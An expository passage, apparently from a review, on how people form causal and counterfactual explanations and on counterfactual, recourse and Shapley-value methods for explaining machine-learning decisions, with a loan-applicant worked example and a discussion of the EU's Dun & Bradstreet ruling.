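People often give different answers when they complete "It happened because…" and "It wouldn't have happened if…", though the answers might be expected to match if people choose causes by imagining alternatives. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, describes a story about a man who drives home from work by an unusual route and is hit by a drunk driver who swerves into him. Participants tended to say that the drunk driver caused the crash. But when they imagined how it could have turned out differently, they tended to imagine the man taking his regular route. Celar and Byrne credit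 this finding to Mandel and Lehman.

Either change would have prevented the crash, so the difference condition allows both answers. The correlation account partly explains the "because" answer. Suppose the man takes the unusual route one day in ten, and a drunk driver swerves across that road one day in a thousand. If people followed these odds alone, the crash would have a correlation of 0.32 with the drunk driver and 0.03 with the route. With s at 0.73, the correlations are 0.68 and 0.63, so rarity only slightly favors the drunk driver. But drunk driving is also forbidden, and the experiments with the pens suggest that this would widen the gap. None of this explains why people choose the route when they complete "if only".

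In Byrne's other example, a woman can win chocolates if she does a multiplication in her head within 30 seconds. She chooses one of two sealed envelopes and gets a hard sum, such as 67 × 83, while the other envelope holds an easy one, such as 7 × 3. She fails. Experimenters asked participants to give the best explanation they could. Those who started with "It wouldn't have happened if…" mostly cited things she controlled, typically her choice of envelope. Those who started with "It happened because…" cited things she controlled only as often as things she didn't, such as the short time, the lack of pen and paper, her poor mathematics or bad luck.

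The envelope answer also shows that people don't choose "if only" causes just because they would make good advice. The woman could not have known which envelope held the easy sum, so she could learn nothing from having chosen the wrong one.

Byrne thinks people draw both kinds of answer from the same set of imagined possibilities but use different cues to choose among them. For "because", they look for a strong cause that goes together with the outcome, and may also consider how simple or likely the explanation is. For "if only", they look for whatever they can most easily replace in their picture of events, such as swapping the first envelope for the second or the unusual route for the regular one. They also tend to imagine changing actions more than failures to act, so they expect an investor to feel more regret if she lost money by switching shares than by keeping them.

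Another experiment shows that imagined alternatives do affect causal judgments. Participants considered a runner who takes a painkiller, suffers fatigue as a side effect and narrowly loses a race. They judged the painkiller to be more of a cause if an alternative without side effects was available, and less of a cause if the only alternative had the same side effects. The drug she took and its effects on her were the same in both versions.

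Byrne's explanation fits the evidence, but it is less precise than the correlation account. It lists cues that make an alternative easy to imagine but does not weight them, so we cannot use it to predict which "if only" answer people will choose when one event is controllable and another is unusual.

Some studies compare matched pairs of causal and counterfactual explanations, such as "because you owe 10,000" and "if you had owed 8,750". Matching isolates the effect of the wording, but it leaves out the difference in which causes people mention. When free to choose, people might explain a refusal by saying that the applicant's income is too low, and then say that she would have got the loan if she hadn't bought a car on credit.

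### One possibility or two

Matched explanations may still affect listeners differently. According to Byrne's theory, people understand a sentence by building mental models, each representing one possibility. "If there are roses, then there are lilies" at first makes them think of one possibility, in which the shop has both flowers. They may realise there are others, but they don't picture them straight away. "If there had been roses, there would have been lilies" makes them think of two from the start, the imagined one with both flowers and the real one with neither, and they have to keep track of which is real.

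Orenes and colleagues tested this by tracking people's eye movements as they listened to a story about a flower shop. The screen showed a picture of roses and lilies, the same picture crossed out, and two similar pictures of carnations and poppies. When listeners heard "if there had been roses", they tended to look at the roses and lilies. As they heard "there would have been lilies", they looked at the crossed-out version within a few hundred milliseconds, then back and forth between the two. Listeners who heard the factual "if there are roses" tended to look only at the roses and lilies. Celar and Byrne report that people who hear a causal sentence also look only at the pictures of what happened.

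The theory also predicts which conclusions people will draw. Suppose they hear "If Abi had pressed the button, the machine would have stopped", and then learn that the machine did not stop. They are far more likely to conclude that Abi didn't press the button than people who instead heard "If Abi pressed the button, the machine stopped". The conclusion follows equally well from both sentences, but according to the theory only the first makes people picture Abi not pressing the button before they learn that the machine did not stop.

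The eye movements are good evidence that a counterfactual brings both possibilities to mind. They don't show that people then understand the event better, so experiments on AI explanations have had to test that separately. People may produce fewer counterfactuals than causal explanations because holding two possibilities in mind takes more effort. In McEleney and Byrne's study, participants who wrote a diary entry about made-up events used far more causal sentences like "I didn't make new friends because I didn't go to my neighbour's party" than counterfactuals like "I would have made new friends if I had gone".

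People may choose causes by imagining alternatives, even though "because" makes listeners picture only the facts. A speaker can consider many alternatives before naming a cause, while the listener hears only the one they name.

*Learning from explanations* reports that people who know how the causes combine can infer from an explanation whether the cited cause was normal or abnormal. Suppose an applicant assumes that a lender refuses only people who have both a low income and a large debt. If she is told she was refused "because you owe 10,000", she may infer that a debt like hers is unusual. But if most applicants owe as much, and the lender's software picked debt only because it has the largest weight in the formula, the explanation would be true and still mislead her about how she compares with other applicants.

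### Causes that push

Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that all causal judgments rest on imagined alternatives. They think a cause produces its effect by transferring energy or force to it, as one billiard ball does when it hits another. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* notes that some scholars think an account of causation doesn't need counterfactuals at all. Causal pluralists say that people recognise some causes by the difference they make and others by the force they exert. The crash seems to support the pluralists, because the drunk driver physically hit the man's car, while the route only put the man in the way. People may therefore cite the driver as the cause and the route as what would have made a difference.

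Theories based on force have had some success with judgments about physical events, but they have more trouble with the effects of norms and probability. For example, the professor and the assistant each removed one pen in the same way, but participants treated only the professor as the cause when he had broken a rule.

Quillien and Lucas tested judgments about a physical event by showing 357 participants videos of a game like pinball. A flipper at the top sends a ball to one of two lower flippers, which then directs it either into a bucket, which wins the game, or off the screen. In every video that participants rated, the ball went into a bucket. They rated how far the player had won because the top flipper sent the ball the way it did. The average rating was 7.11 out of 9 when the other lower flipper pointed away from its bucket, but 4.95 when it pointed towards its bucket. The ball never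 touched that flipper, so its direction mattered only because of what would have happened if the ball had gone the other way.

A pluralist can reply that people were asked why the player won, which invites them to think about differences, and that someone who sees one ball knock another aside may still not need to imagine an alternative. That may be right for collisions, but it doesn't explain the answers about the sealed envelopes. There, people said the woman failed "because she was not allowed to use a pen and paper", even though a missing pen can't physically act on anything.

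## How are counterfactual explanations of a model computed, and do people want what the algorithms optimise?

When people complete an "if only" sentence, they change whatever they can most easily imagine being different. A program that explains a model needs an explicit rule for choosing among the many changes that would flip the output, and the usual rule is to choose the smallest. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this rule into an optimisation problem, and most later methods are variations on their method.

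### Finding the nearest approval

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, write the problem as

minimise ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C × θ(x′, x).

Here x is the actual input, x′ is a candidate counterfactual, h is the model and y′ is the output the person wanted. The loss ℓ measures how far the model's output for x′ is from y′. The distance θ measures how much x′ differs from x, and the positive number C sets how heavily distance counts.

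For the refused loan applicant, x is an income of 40, savings of 5 and a debt of 10. Her score h is 2 × income + 3 × savings − 4 × debt, the threshold y′ is 60, and the loss is (h − y′)². Her actual application has a distance of 0 and a loss of (55 − 60)² = 25. Raising her income to 42.5 reduces the loss to 0 but increases the distance.

Wachter and colleagues measured distance with a scaled L1 norm, according to *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021). This norm divides the size of each feature's change by a number that puts the features on a common scale, then adds up the results. Suppose the lender divides each change by the amount that feature typically varies among applicants, which is 10 for income, 2 for savings and 4 for debt.

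The search uses gradient descent. The program works out how a small change in each feature would affect the total, shifts every feature slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats until the total stops falling. If C is 8, the lowest total is at an income of 42.4, with savings and debt unchanged. The score there is 59.8, so the loss is 0.04, the distance is 0.24 and the total is 0.04 + 8 × 0.24 = 1.96. Approval requires an income of 42.5, but the total there is 2, so the search returns a counterfactual that would still be refused. Reducing C to 0.8 raises the income to 42.49, which is still too low. Aiming for a score of 61 solves the problem, because with C at 8 the search then ends at an income of 42.9 and a score of 60.8.

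Gradient descent needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its input. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, usually gives the same output after a small change in input, so the search has no slope to follow. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, used a different search for a tree that decides on loans. Their program lists the endpoints that lead to approval, compares the path to each with the applicant's own path to find which answers would have to change, and ranks the results by distance.

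### The distance measure chooses the explanation

The applicant needs five more points, and a change to any one of her three features could provide them:

| Change | Size in thousands | Size divided by typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 42.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Savings from 5 to 6.67 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Debt from 10 to 8.75 | 1.25 | 0.31 |

Measured in thousands, the debt change is the smallest, so the lender's letter would cite a debt of 8,750. After scaling, the income change is the smallest, so the letter would cite an income of 42,500. The choice of scale determines which explanation the applicant gets, even though she and the formula are the same. Some scaling is unavoidable when features have different units, because a year of age can't be compared directly with a thousand in savings.

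The scale can also depend on the other applicants. If their savings typically varied by 10 instead of 2, the change in her savings would count as 0.17, and she would get a letter about her savings.

The nearest counterfactual also depends on how the changes are combined. With the L1 norm, each extra point of score requires a distance of 0.05 through income, 0.17 through savings and about 0.06 through debt, so the solution with the smallest total distance changes only income. Some later methods use the L2 norm instead, which squares the changes before adding them and so favours several small changes over one large one. With the same scaling, the nearest approval is an income of about 41,450, savings of 5,090 and a debt of 9,540. This counterfactual is correct, but few applicants would find it as easy to follow as one that changes a single number.

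Keane and colleagues knew of no user study showing which distance measure best matches people's sense of how close two cases are. They also point out that a small distance doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation. For example, a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two, but nobody could build or buy it.

### What later methods add

Researchers have added other criteria to distance, partly to avoid results like this:

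- Validity means that the counterfactual input really does get the other output. An income of 42.4 fails this test.
- Sparsity means that few features change. The income counterfactual changes one feature and the L2 counterfactual changes three.
- Realism means that the counterfactual input resembles cases that occur in the data. Computer scientists often call this "plausibility", although it has nothing to do with how convincing the explanation is.
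- Diversity means offering several counterfactuals that differ from one another, such as one for income, one for savings and one for debt.
- Actionability means changing only what the person could change. A program should not tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had been younger.

Realism became a concern because the closest counterfactual can depend on quirks of the model. Kuhl and colleagues compare such counterfactuals to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the model's output. Keane and colleagues describe a counterfactual for a recording of electrical activity in the brain, generated with the method of Wachter and colleagues. It was only 3.88 away from the original recording, but it contained a spike unlike anything in the data. A real recording from the dataset, used for comparison, was 38.29 away.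 Another group found that up to 36% of the counterfactuals from some methods were unlike the data.

An algorithm can ensure realism by searching only regions where the data are dense. A stricter method uses only cases from the training data, which usually makes the counterfactual more distant. Suppose the only approved applicants in the lender's records are the neighbour with a debt of 8 and the cousin with an income of 45, who otherwise match the refused applicant. Both are at a scaled distance of 0.5 from her, twice as far as an income of 42.5 would be, so the lender would have to describe a larger change than she needs.

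Actionability is harder to automate, because someone has to list which features people can change and in which direction. Choudhury and colleagues, for example, let their program raise an applicant's income and credit score but never lower them. Such lists treat each feature separately, so they miss cases where changing one feature changes another. For instance, using savings to pay off debt lowers both.

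### Which counterfactuals always exist

Some combinations of desirable properties are impossible. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define nine properties and prove which of them a method can have together. For example, no method can satisfy all of these conditions for every model and input:

- it always provides at least one explanation;
- the explanation cites only values that the case does not already have;
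- every possible case with those values gets a different output from the original case.

The compatible combinations give five types of counterfactual. "Necessary" reasons are values in the case whose loss changes the output. "Sufficient" reasons are values whose presence leads to a different output.

| Type | What it claims | Does one always exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Any case that lacks one of these values gets a different output | No |
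| Sceptical necessary | Replacing all these values in this case, with any others, changes the output | No |
| Global sufficient | Any case with these values gets a different output | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient | Any case with these values gets a different output, and this case has none of them | No |
| Credulous sufficient | Giving this case these new values changes its output | Yes |

Their example is a program that suggests where to take a friend. It suggests the beach if the weather is hot, and the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it suggests the cinema. On a hot day, the heat is a necessary reason for the suggestion, because the suggestion would have been different in any other weather.

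The program suggests the cinema on a freezing day with a friend who likes reading. There is no necessary reason for this suggestion, because the program would still suggest the cinema if the weather were mild or if the friend liked climbing. "If she had liked skiing" is a credulous sufficient reason, because the program would then suggest the mountains. But it isn't a sceptical one, because the program still suggests the cinema for a friend who likes skiing when the weather is mild. "If it had been hot" is a sceptical sufficient reason, because the program always suggests the beach in hot weather.

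Credulous and global sufficient reasons always exist because the model gives a different output for at least one other input. The values in which that input differs from the original form a credulous reason, and a complete description of that input is a global one. Amgoud and Cooper prove that all methods that minimise a distance, like that of Wachter and colleagues, produce the credulous type.

"If you had owed 8,750" is therefore true only if the applicant's income and savings stay the same. If the lender accepts no applications with debts above 20, an income of 70 is a sceptical sufficient reason, because even an applicant with no savings and a debt of 20 would score 140 − 80 = 60. This explanation holds whatever else changes, but the applicant would have to earn 30,000 more instead of 2,500 more.

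Amgoud and Cooper think necessary reasons suit people best when they exist, because such reasons are short and cover many alternatives at once. They based this on psychological research about what people prefer and did not test it on users. The loan applicant has no necessary reason, so this kind of explanation would not help her. "If your debt had not been 10,000" fails because a debt of 11,000 would also have led to a refusal, and her other features have the same problem.

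If counterfactuals must be actionable, there may be no explanation even of the credulous type. An applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 5 would score only 55 even with no debt, so a program that may change only debt cannot find a counterfactual.

### Few methods tested on people

Most of these criteria rest on researchers' intuitions about what users want. In 2021, Keane and colleagues reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, which described 100 distinct methods. Only 36 papers (31%) included a user study, and 21% tested a specific method on people. Many of the other user studies used counterfactuals that no method had generated, so they could show whether counterfactuals help people but not which algorithm produces good ones. Only 7% of the methods had user studies that addressed their detailed properties. Several of the studies below respond to this review.

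Sparsity was one of the few criteria that researchers had tested directly. The methods in the review range from changing one or two features to changing between 8 and 30. Keane and colleagues describe studies in which Förster and colleagues varied the number of changes and found that people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with only one. If that holds for loans, a letter that mentions both income and debt might please the applicant more than a letter that mentions just one of them.

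### Closest or realistic?

Kuhl and colleagues built an online game to test counterfactuals on people with no prior knowledge of the subject. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), participants look after a pack of aliens called shubs. In each of 12 rounds they choose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determines whether the pack grows or shrinks. After every second round, one group sees its recent choices along with counterfactuals that show which diets would have worked better, while the control group sees only its choices.

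In the first experiment, the pack grew more when fed more leaves of plant 2, up to five, but only if the diet also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. Among the 39 participants analysed, those who saw counterfactuals had larger packs than the control group from round 9 onwards. Nobody in the control group had got above the minimum of two shubs by the last round. A second experiment with 43 participants used a simpler rule without plant 5, and the counterfactual group was ahead from round 5.

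A participant could do well in this game by copying the suggested diets without working out the rule. In the first experiment, people who saw counterfactuals were also better at saying which plants mattered, so they had learned something about the rule. In the second experiment, they were no better at this than the control group, although their packs were larger.

The later experiment in *Keep Your Friends Close* gave everyone counterfactuals. One group saw the closest ones and the other saw realistic ones, which had to come from the training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected realistic counterfactuals to help people more, because they would give a better picture of the data. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed 74, after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave repetitive answers.

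The group that saw the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs, but the difference was significant only in rounds 11 and 12, not across the whole game. The two groups were about equally good at identifying which plants mattered. They also gave similar helpfulness ratings, averaging 3.70 for the closest counterfactuals and 3.64 for the realistic ones.

This is weak evidence in favour of the closest counterfactuals. More people were excluded from the realistic group (16) than from the closest group (10), which may have affected the comparison. Realism was also unlikely to help in this setting because, as Kuhl and colleagues point out, someone who knows nothing about alien diets has no reason to find one diet more likely than another. A loan applicant knows that hardly anyone doubles their income in a month, so she might well reject an unrealistic counterfactual that a player of the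 game would accept.

### Personal costs

Choudhury and colleagues used a more familiar setting, asking people to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan and to choose between two ways to get approved. The applications listed income, credit score, employment, education and loan size.

In a pilot, 20 online workers repeatedly chose between two options, one with the smaller ordinary distance and the other with the smaller weighted distance. The weights were the researchers' guesses about how hard each feature is to change. Participants chose the option with the smaller ordinary distance about 64% of the time and the other about 36%. Ordinary distance therefore predicted their choices better than chance (50%), and weighted distance did worse than chance. Even so, a measure that researchers use to define the best explanation should arguably do better than 64%.

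Participants' comments suggested why. One participant said they would rather move from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan, which contradicted the researchers' weights. Participants also ranked the features in different orders, so no single set of weights could have suited them all.

In the main study, 41 people each took part in two interviews. In the first, they chose between two options 25 times. The researchers used these choices to estimate a personal weight for each feature with a Bradley-Terry model, which uses pairwise choices to infer how strongly someone prefers each item. The second interview included 15 new pairs, in which one option had the smaller ordinary distance and the other had the smaller distance under the participant's own weights. Participants chose the option that matched their weights 80.2% of the time.

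The interviewers also looked for limits. When a participant preferred to raise their income from 5,000 to 5,500 a month, for example, the interviewer increased the figure step by step until the participant changed their mind or rejected both options. Many participants had clear thresholds. One would not consider a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out income rises of more than 20%, because they would require a new job. Rounding the figures made no difference. Participants chose the rounded option about half the time, although the researchers had expected them to prefer 5,500 to 5,257.29.

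Choudhury and colleagues combined these results in a two-stage model of how people choose. In this model, people first discard any option that exceeds one of their limits, and then choose the remaining option with the smallest personally weighted distance. Suppose the loan applicant finds income three times as hard to change as savings or debt. The weighted distances are 0.75 for income, 0.83 for savings and 0.31 for debt, so she should choose to reduce her debt. But if she can't pay off more than 1,000, she should discard the debt option at the first stage and choose the income option.

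The model predicted people's choices correctly in 27 of 32 cases (84.37%), the only cases out of 369 in which both options were within the participant's limits. With so few cases, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. Choudhury and colleagues also warn of overfitting, since they built the model from the same data. The 80.2% figure is better evidence for personal weights, because the researchers estimated the weights in one interview and tested them on new choices in another. All the choices were hypothetical, though, and people might choose differently if they had to act on them.

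A lender using this method would need to learn each applicant's preferences, and 25 comparisons are a lot to ask of someone who has just been refused a loan. Choudhury and colleagues note that limits are easier to collect because applicants can state them.

### Ranges instead of single points

An explanation could also give people a range of values that would change the output. The lender could tell the applicant that it would have approved any application with an income of 43,000 to 45,000, savings of 5,000 to 6,000 and a debt of 9,000 to 10,000. Even the worst combination in these ranges scores 86 + 15 − 40 = 61. A range gives her some room for error and more information about the model's decision boundary.

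Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested such intervals with 236 people who estimated house prices with a model's help. Participants saw either no explanation, feature attributions, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 less.

In the first 20 trials, participants saw the model's estimate along with any explanation, and then estimated the true price. Those who saw intervals were significantly closer to the true price than those who saw no explanation. The other two groups were also closer, but not significantly. In the next 20 trials, participants predicted the model's estimate before seeing it, and none of the explanations made a significant difference.

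In the last 30 trials, participants chose whether to rely on the model's estimate or their own. The interval group relied on the model more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the house's ten features.

Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, so their results don't support their conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the others. Intervals did better than giving no explanation, while single points narrowly failed to, but that doesn't mean that intervals are better than single points. Intervals also didn't help people predict the model's estimates. Participants may have estimated the true price more accurately only because they made better use of the model's estimate, which they could do without understanding how the model arrived at it.

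### What EU law requires

Wachter and colleagues also proposed counterfactuals as a way to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. They discuss explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. Keane and colleagues attribute much of the interest in counterfactuals to this legal argument, but note that it depends on people being able to understand them.

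The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Only its preamble mentions an explanation of the particular decision, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether the regulation created a binding right to one. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

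The agency told CK her score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency disclosed nothing more, arguing that the rest was a trade secret. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, another Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert's list included the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

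The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in CK's position are entitled to an explanation that enables them to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). MLex's summary, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), adds that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used. The company can do this without disclosing its algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

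A single counterfactual reveals little of a company's formula, which suits a company that wants to keep it secret, but a diverse set can reveal much more. Suppose the lender told the loan applicant that 2,500 more income, 1,670 more savings or 1,250 less debt would each have been just enough. If she knew that the formula was just a weighted sum of the features, she could work out that the weights were in the ratio 2 to 3 to 4. Under the ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or a court instead of simply withholding the explanation. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the person's right to know.

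## When is an explanation of a model a causal explanation?

"We refused the loan because you owe 10,000" can be a claim about the lender's program or about the world. On the first reading, the debt figure entered into the program lowered the score, and anyone who can run the program can check this by entering a different figure. On the second, the applicant's borrowing helped bring about the refusal. Checking that requires knowing how debt, income and savings affect each other in people's lives, and the program doesn't contain that information.

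Causation in a model can run in the opposite direction to causation in the world. When a program diagnoses flu from a patient's temperature, the high reading causes the output "flu", even though the flu caused the high temperature. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) therefore treats the program as a separate causal system, in which the inputs cause the output regardless of the causal relations outside the computer.

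Some explanations presented as causal cover only the model's own computation. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) studies networks whose units output zero whenever their total input is negative. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a single linear formula within each. The paper's algorithm finds the region around a given input and lists the inequalities that guarantee the same decision there. The list is exact, but it doesn't show how the inputs affect one another outside the network. People who want to change a decision usually need that information, though an engineer verifying the network may not.

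### Equations for the world

A structural causal model supplies the missing information. It has an equation for each variable it explains, and it leaves some background variables unexplained. Suppose that people add 0.2 to their savings for each extra 1 of income. A model of the loan applicants could then be:

- income = U₁
- savings = 0.2 × income + U₂
- debt = U₃

The U terms stand for everything else that affects each variable, such as a person's job or spending habits. The equations work in one direction only, even though we could rearrange them algebraically. A raise of 1 adds 0.2 to the applicant's savings, but a gift of 0.2 to her savings doesn't raise her income by 1.

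An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this framework, writes do(savings = 7) for setting savings to 7. Setting savings to 7 differs from observing savings of 7. A lender who sees 7 in an applicant's account can infer that her income is probably above average. If he instead pays money into the account until it holds 7, he learns nothing about her income.

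### What happens when the applicant acts

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) use these tools to criticise the use of counterfactual explanations as advice. The nearest counterfactual describes a state in which the applicant would get the loan, but not what would happen if she tried to reach that state.

Their calculation follows three steps that Pearl proposed. The first, abduction, works out the applicant's own background values from what the lender knows about her. With an income of 40 and savings of 5, her U₂ is 5 − 8 = −3. Next comes the action, here a raise of d, which sets her income to 40 + d. The last step, prediction, recalculates everything that depends on income. Her savings become 0.2 × (40 + d) − 3 = 5 + 0.2d, and her score becomes

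2 × (40 + d) + 3 × (5 + 0.2d) − 4 × 10 = 55 + 2.6d.

She reaches a score of 60 with a raise of about 1,920, because the extra savings also raise her score. The nearest counterfactual has a raise of 2,500, and she could match it exactly only if she saved none of the extra income.

The difference is larger in an example from Karimi and colleagues. A woman earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender requires her salary plus five times her balance to reach $225,000. A counterfactual that changes only one feature would raise her salary to $100,000 or her balance to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, raising her salary to $85,000 also raises her balance to $28,000, and together these meet the requirement.

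Side effects can also make a recommendation useless. In another of their examples, farmers learn that a rice paddy at a higher elevation would have a better predicted yield, but moving uphill also lowers the temperature, so the prediction may not change. The same could happen to the loan applicant. If each extra unit of income led her to borrow 0.5 more and save nothing, a raise would change her score by 2 − 4 × 0.5 = 0 per unit, so no raise would get her the loan.

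Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual is guaranteed, in general, to produce the state it describes only if the features a person changes don't affect any others. In the model above, savings and debt meet this condition, but income doesn't. The person must also be able to change each feature separately. When the applicant paid off debt from her savings, a single action changed both. Karimi and colleagues leave such actions to later work.

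They propose searching over actions instead of end states:

minimise cost(A; x) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x).

Here x is the person, h is the lender's model, A is a set of interventions, and x_A is the person after the equations have been used to work out the effects of A. This cost counts only the person's actions, whereas Wachter and colleagues penalised every feature that differed at the end. If the causal model is correct, the lowest-cost action never has a higher cost than acting on the nearest counterfactual.

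To show this on real data, Karimi and colleagues used German credit records and assumed that age and sex affect the size of a loan, which affects how long people take to repay it. For a 32-year-old man whom the lender's model rated a risk, the older method's advice was to wait six years. The new method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would have taken 42% less effort by the researchers' measure. Across 50 rejected people, following the older advice would have taken 39% more effort on average for one type of model and 65% more for another. Nobody carried out any of this advice. The researchers calculated the differences in effort from equations they had fitted to the data, so the figures depend on those equations and on their assumptions about what causes what.

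The approach also improves on simple lists of features that people can change. Nobody can set their own credit score, for example, but the score may rise when they save more. An applicant could also receive money from her family and still save from her income as before. A strict intervention would cut the link between income and savings, so Karimi and colleagues add a softer kind that keeps it.

The main obstacle is that lenders don't have the equations. The method assumes the full causal model is available and that no hidden factor affects two of its variables. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full model. It also describes a method that gives recourse with high probability using only a causal graph, which shows what variables affect each variable but not by how much. To draw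 the graph, the lender still needs knowledge of borrowers that its program doesn't supply.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The same choice between explaining the program and explaining the world arises in feature attribution, where many methods use Shapley values. In game theory, a Shapley value is one player's fair share of what a team has won. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. The calculation starts with no features, adds them one by one, and records how much each addition changes the expected output. This change can depend on the order, so the calculation averages it over all orders.

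When the calculation has added only some features, it has to fill in values for the rest to find the expected output. Janzing and colleagues show why it matters how this is done. Suppose a model reads two features, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. The features are always equal, and each equals 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. For example, x₁ could record whether an applicant owns a home, and x₂ whether she pays property tax, in a town where every homeowner pays it and nobody else does. For an applicant with the values (1, 1), the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and the calculation divides that 0.5 between the two features.

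Conditional Shapley values fill in the missing features from cases that match the features already added. Interventional ones fill them in from all cases:

| Features added | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25. In the interventional column, adding x₂ never changes the expected output, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

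The conditional numbers measure how much a feature helps someone guess the output. Anyone who learns that the applicant pays property tax can tell that she owns a home, and can therefore predict the output. The interventional numbers instead measure how much the output depends on the value entered in each field. Changing only the property tax field would not change the output.

Janzing and colleagues think only the interventional values explain the algorithm, since an explanation shouldn't give credit to a feature the algorithm ignores. Lundberg and Lee, who created the widely used SHAP software, defined their values with conditional averages but used interventional averages as an approximation because they were easier to calculate. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, which gave Janzing and colleagues a practical reason to make their argument. They think the approximation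 was already the right quantity and the changes made it worse.

A drawback of this solution is that, to show that x₂ doesn't matter, it has to run the model on an applicant who pays property tax but owns no home, and no such person exists. A second model that outputs x₂ instead of x₁ would give every real applicant the same result as the first, but its interventional values would be 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, the reverse of the first model's. Someone checking the code would want to see that difference, but an applicant might reasonably wonder why her explanation depends on imaginary people.

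*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) takes the opposing view. Its method also intervenes on features, but in the world instead of in the model's input fields. Owning a home (x₁) makes people pay property tax (x₂), but paying the tax wouldn't make anyone a homeowner, so x₁ still gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. The result is the same if x₁ and x₂ share a common cause. But if x₂ caused x₁, setting x₂ to 1 would also make x₁ equal 1, and each feature would get 0.25. The model would still ignore x₂, but x₂ would get credit for its effect on x₁.

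For the refused applicant, suppose the average applicant has an income of 45, savings of 6 and a debt of 9, for a score of 72. Her score of 55 is 17 points lower. With the savings equation above, the methods divide those points as follows:

| Feature | Interventional | Causal | Causal, causes always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | −11.5 | −13 |
| Savings | −3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Debt | −4 | −4 | −4 |

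The interventional values are each feature's weight times its distance from the average. They attribute a loss of 3 points to her savings. But her savings are exactly what the equation predicts for her income, so those 3 points are an indirect effect of earning less. The causal values split those points between income and savings. The last column, which follows an idea by Frye and colleagues, uses only orders in which causes come before their effects, and attributes all 3 points to income.

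Heskes and colleagues think people would find the causal values more natural. They trained a model to predict bike rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared 10 October and 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional values were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal values also attributed them partly to the season. This fits norm theory, in which unusual events stand out, because 13°C is cool for October but mild for December. The argument is only theoretical, and Heskes and colleagues call for user studies to test it.

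They are also wary of always putting causes first. Take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input normally gets a value of 0.25. If someone declares that the first input comes earlier in the causal order, its value changes to 0 and the second input's to 0.5, even though neither input affects the other.

Janzing and Heskes disagree about which question to ask, so further calculation won't settle it. Researchers were still arguing about this in February 2026, when *cc-Shapley* maintained that measuring a feature's importance "needs causal context".

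### When either of two faults is enough

Shapley values spread credit over every feature, whereas people usually name one event as the cause. To decide whether an event caused a particular outcome, many researchers start from the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A.

The but-for test fails when an outcome has two causes and either would have been enough. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has missed a payment in the past year and anyone who has been in their job for less than six months. An applicant with both faults would still have been refused if she had only one, so neither fault passes the test. Amgoud and Cooper likewise count only the pair of faults as a necessary reason for the refusal.

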